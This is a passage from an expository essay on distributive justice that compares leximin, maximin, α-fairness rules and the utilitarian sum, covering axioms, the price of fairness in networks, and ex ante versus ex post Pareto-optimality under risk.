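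Moulin describes a similar result, in which leximin is the only rule based on levels alone that satisfies strong Pareto, anonymity and the *Pigou–Dalton principle*. This principle requires that moving a fixed amount from a better-off to a worse-off person never makes things worse if it narrows the gap between them. Relabelling 3 as 4 turns the choice between (2, 3) and (1, 5) into one between (2, 4) and (1, 5). Moving 1 from the better-off to the worse-off person in (1, 5) gives (2, 4). The principle therefore favours (2, 4), so the rule must favour (2, 3).

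These two premises are in tension, because a transfer that keeps the total constant has a clear meaning only if one person's loss can equal another's gain, and the restriction to levels treats that comparison as meaningless.

The restriction makes sense when people can rank outcomes but have no common scale for them. Moulin gives the example of three people who share six objects, two each, and agree on how to rank all fifteen possible pairs. Leximin can select a division from that ranking alone, while maximising the sum requires a number for each pair. But bandwidth, working time and electricity are measured in ordinary units, so a planner can usually tell when one person's gain is a thousand times another's loss, and needs a moral reason to ignore that information.

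d'Aspremont and Gevers also show that replacing comparisons of levels with comparisons of gains leads to the sum of utilities instead of leximin. In their view, the two rules differ only in the information they use. They add that once a planner can compare people at all, saving the cost of gathering more information is not a convincing reason to prefer leximin.

### Whether equality and efficiency support maximin

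One might defend absolute priority as the natural result of caring about both equality and efficiency, and a 2005 proof by Tungodden and Vallentyne seems to show this. They make three assumptions. First, a Pareto improvement always makes an outcome more just. Second, when neither outcome is a Pareto improvement on the other, even after people swap places, the more equal one is more just. Third, a perfectly equal outcome is more equal than any unequal one.

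These assumptions imply that a higher minimum is always more just. Suppose the worst-off person has 2 in outcome x and 1.99 in outcome y, and everyone has 1.995 in a third outcome, z. Everyone does better in x than in z, so x is more just than z. Outcome z is more just than y because it is either a Pareto improvement on y or more equal. So x is more just than y.

Barrett (2018), in *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, objects that the assumptions are inconsistent under any reasonable view of equality. Let x be (2, 2, 100, 1000, 10,000) and y be (1.99, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01, 2.01). The argument above implies that x is more just. But y is almost perfectly equal, x is extremely unequal, and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so the second assumption implies that y is more just.

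A defender could deny that y is more equal, so Barrett supports the judgement with a proof. The comparison is between (9, 15, 15) and (14, 14, 50).

The distribution (9, 15, 15) is more equal than (14, 14, 50), although its minimum is lower. Moving 2 units from the person with 9 to one of the people with 15 widens the gap between them and gives (7, 15, 17). Moving 8 units from the person with 15 to the person with 17 widens another gap and gives (7, 7, 25). Doubling every entry then gives (14, 14, 50), which leaves the ratios between people unchanged and increases the absolute gaps. For views of equality that consider only absolute gaps, Barrett gives a similar proof that adds a constant instead of doubling.

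The objection applies to leximin too, since it also ranks any outcome with a higher minimum above one with a lower minimum. Barrett finds that the other published proofs he examines either use a similar assumption about equality or do not mention equality. Hammond's proof seems to be an exception, but Hammond equity does not always favour equality. Bosmans and Ooghe point out that it ranks (11, 11, 1000, 1000) at least as high as (10, 100, 1000, 1000), although the first is more unequal by the Gini coefficient and several other standard measures.

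Their own proof of maximin uses a weaker condition. It applies only when one person is worst off and everyone else is equally well off. In those cases, closing the gap reduces inequality by any standard measure. Barrett does not discuss this proof, and its premises are consistent. But an egalitarian who relies on it has to explain why equality should decide those cases but not the choice between (9, 15, 15) and (14, 14, 50).

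Barrett's preferred solution is to count the total as well as equality, which gives up absolute priority. Egalitarians could instead limit their principle to the distributions that real societies can produce, or reject the Pareto principle and accept some levelling down. None of this affects people who favour the worst-off because they are badly off rather than because others have more. They need a different argument, one that explains why the priority should be absolute.

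### One person against many

The most common objection to absolute priority is that it ignores how much others could gain and how many of them there are. In *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, Sen accepts that favouring the worse-off of two people can be reasonable, but doubts that one person's interests should take priority over those of a billion others.

Moulin's example of locating a public facility is less extreme. Suppose 99 households live at one end of a 10-kilometre road and one household lives at the other. Minimising the longest journey puts the facility in the middle, 5 kilometres from everyone. Minimising total travel puts it beside the 99. Choosing the middle shortens the remote household's journey by 5 kilometres but lengthens the others' journeys by 495 kilometres in total. Moulin finds the middle more appealing for a post office or police station, which meets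 a basic need, and the site beside the 99 more appealing for a swimming pool.

A *non-aggregationist* replies that the 495 kilometres are spread across 99 households, each of which travels 5 kilometres further, while the remote household avoids a journey of 10. If we compare households one at a time, the remote household has at least as much at stake as any other and would otherwise be worse off than the rest, so its claim is the strongest. Bosmans and Ooghe note that in 2010 Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden derived maximin from a condition of this kind.

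The reply is persuasive when the individual stakes are similar, but absolute priority applies however much they differ. Both rules reject a move from (1, 2) to (0.99, 100), where one person loses 0.01 and the other gains 98. There is only one person on each side, so refusing to add up gains across people cannot justify the verdict. A non-aggregationist who compared the sizes of individual claims would accept the move. To reject it, one has to hold that the size of a gain never matters if the person who would gain is better off than the person who would lose.

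Sen also replies that the objection to sacrificing large gains assumes we can compare gains between people. If we know only who is better off, we cannot say that one person's gain is larger than another's loss. But we can still count people, so this reply does not answer the objection about a billion people.

The sum of utilities has the opposite problem. Suppose one person would gain 5 from a change and two others would each lose 3. The sum rises if we count only the first person and one of the others, but falls if we count all three. Sen argues that the sum can still be criticised for neglecting the worse-off in small groups, even though leximin gives extreme results in large ones.

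### Rules between the sum and leximin

A planner can also give extra weight to the worse-off without making their priority absolute. Moulin derives a family of rules that do this, starting from the axioms above. If a rule is continuous, satisfies strong Pareto and anonymity, and ignores unconcerned people, it ranks outcomes by a sum g(u₁) + … + g(uₙ), where g is an increasing function. If multiplying all outcomes by the same positive number never changes the ranking, g must be a power function or a logarithm. The Pigou–Dalton principle then rules out functions that reward inequality. For positive outcomes, this leaves three kinds of rule:

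- maximise the sum of uᵖ, with p above 0 and at most 1;
- maximise the sum of log u, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the outcomes, as in Nash's bargaining solution;
- maximise the sum of −1/u^q, with q above 0.

These are the α-fairness formulas used in networks, with α equal to 1 − p, 1 and 1 + q respectively. The rule approaches leximin as q grows. For example, it selects (3, 9) over (4, 4) when q is 2, but switches to (4, 4) once q exceeds about 2.07.

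The table applies five rules to two problems. In the first, adapted from Moulin, ten people share a radio. Nine like only one station and the tenth likes only another, and each person's outcome is the share of time their station is on. In the second, the worst-off person would fall from 1 to 0.9 so that others could each rise from 10 to 11, and the last column shows how many others must gain to justify the loss.

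| Rule | Time for the nine | Time for the one | Others who must gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Product | 90% | 10% | 2 |
| q = 1 | 75% | 25% | 13 |
| q = 5 | 59% | 41% | about 183,000 |
| Leximin | 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

Every rule in the table except leximin allows enough small gains to outweigh a loss to the worst-off person, although the number needed can be enormous. These rules are the strongest alternative to absolute priority, because they keep strong Pareto, continuity and independence of unconcerned people, and they favour the worse-off whenever q is positive. Their weakness is that the axioms do not determine q, so someone has to choose it.

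Moulin prefers the product for the radio partly because it discourages people from misreporting their enjoyment. Suppose two people like different stations equally. If one reports only half their real enjoyment, leximin gives that person's station two-thirds of the time to equalise the reported outcomes. Under the sum, a person can gain by exaggerating. The product ignores the scale on which each person reports, so neither lie changes the result. But Moulin thinks equal time is more appropriate for people far from home who each want news from their own town, because the broadcasts then meet a need.

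### How much total benefit priority can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, in *The Price of Fairness*, calculate the largest share of total utility that max-min fairness can sacrifice. They assume that the set of feasible utilities is convex and compact, and that each of the n players could get the same maximum, scaled to 1, if the planner favoured that player alone. The loss relative to the highest possible total is then at most

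1 − 4n/(n + 1)².

For proportional fairness, which maximises the product of utilities, the corresponding limit is 1 − (2√n − 1)/n.

| Players | Max-min fairness | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25% | 17.9% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 100 | 96.1% | 81% |

To derive the first limit, let φ be the highest utility that all players can have at once. The fair total is at least nφ. Because the feasible set is convex, there are non-negative weights, adding up to 1, for which the weighted average of the utilities is at most φ in every feasible outcome. Each player can get 1 alone, so no weight exceeds φ. The players' weighted shortfall from 1 is at least 1 − φ, so their total shortfall is at least (1 − φ)/φ, and no feasible total exceeds n + 1 − 1/φ. The ratio of nφ to this bound is smallest at φ = 2/(n + 1), where it equals 4n/(n + 1)².

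This derivation uses only the first pass, so the same limit holds for any bottleneck optimum. Continuing to the second-worst outcome does not make the worst case worse.

The limit can be reached for every n. The earlier network with one long flow and two short ones reaches it for three players, since max-min fairness gives a total of 1.5 instead of 2. With three links in a row, three short flows and two long ones, each flow gets ⅓, and the total is 5/3 instead of 3, a loss of 44.4%. Losses on real networks can be much smaller than in the worst case, as on Abilene and Google's backbone.

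The loss can be larger when the players' maximum utilities differ. If one of two players could get at most 1 and the other 10, and the planner gives each the same share of their own maximum, the limit on the loss rises from 11.1% to 51.1%. Without convexity, there may be no useful limit. If the only options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0.01), max-min fairness selects the last and loses 98% of the total. An even lottery between the first two would give each player 0.5 on average.

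These figures measure lost utility, not Pareto-inefficiency, since a max-min fair outcome is always Pareto-optimal. A higher total also does not help if the people involved refuse the plan. *The Price of Fairness* cites air traffic control in the United States, where delays cost airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed many schedules that would reduce the total cost, but most remained unused, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

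### Bets that everyone prefers

Leximin guarantees Pareto-optimality for the outcomes the planner applies it to, and under uncertainty these can be either expected or final outcomes. Suppose two people can each have 1 for certain, or toss a fair coin that gives one of them 10 and the other 0. The toss gives each person 5 on average, so both prefer it if they judge by averages. But whoever wins, the smaller final outcome is 0, compared with 1 without the toss. Leximin and maximin therefore reject the toss if the planner applies them to final outcomes.

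An option is Pareto-optimal *ex post* if no feasible final outcome dominates its result, and *ex ante* if no alternative improves someone's prospects without worsening anyone else's. Staying at (1, 1) is Pareto-optimal ex post, because neither (0, 10) nor (10, 0) dominates it, but not ex ante, because the toss raises both people's expected outcomes from 1 to 5.

Applying leximin to expected outcomes removes this problem. Organisers of citizens' assemblies do something similar when they equalise people's chances of selection, since every possible panel leaves somebody out. But this version ranks the toss equal to giving both people 5 for certain, even though the toss always leaves one person with nothing.

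Equal chances can also be the wrong aim. Moulin imagines a rescuer who can reach only one of five sinking boats. Choosing a boat at random would give everyone the same chance of survival, but Moulin thinks nobody would hesitate to help the fullest boat. If all survivors fare equally well and all victims equally badly, leximin applied to final outcomes also favours the fullest boat, because saving more people leaves fewer with the worst outcome.

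John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem turns the problem with the coin toss into a general argument for summing utilities. As Sen explains it, the theorem assumes that individuals and society both follow the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities.

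Sen questions whether society should follow those axioms. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the fairness of a procedure can matter as well as its results. For example, tossing a coin for a prize of 10 seems fairer than giving it to the first person, but the sum ranks the two options equally. This is a good objection to Harsanyi, but it doesn't support leximin applied to final outcomes, which also ranks the two options equally.

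Sen also argues that the utilities in the theorem represent people's choices under risk and need not measure how well off they are. If 0 means destitution, both people might refuse the toss despite its higher average. This objection weakens the theorem as an argument for adding up welfare, but it does not justify rejecting a bet that both people still want to take after considering the risk.

A defender of leximin can reply that the planner knows one person will end up with 0, even though nobody knows who. That person may have a serious complaint if the planner made the bet on their behalf, but a much weaker one if they understood the odds and agreed to it.

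The complaint also becomes less likely if the bet recurs. Over 100 independent tosses, each person would receive about 500 in total, compared with 100 from refusing every time. The chance that either would end up with less than 100 is below one in 100 million billion. A planner who applied leximin to each toss separately would still refuse every bet. When gains and losses accumulate, it therefore makes more sense to judge the series as a whole.
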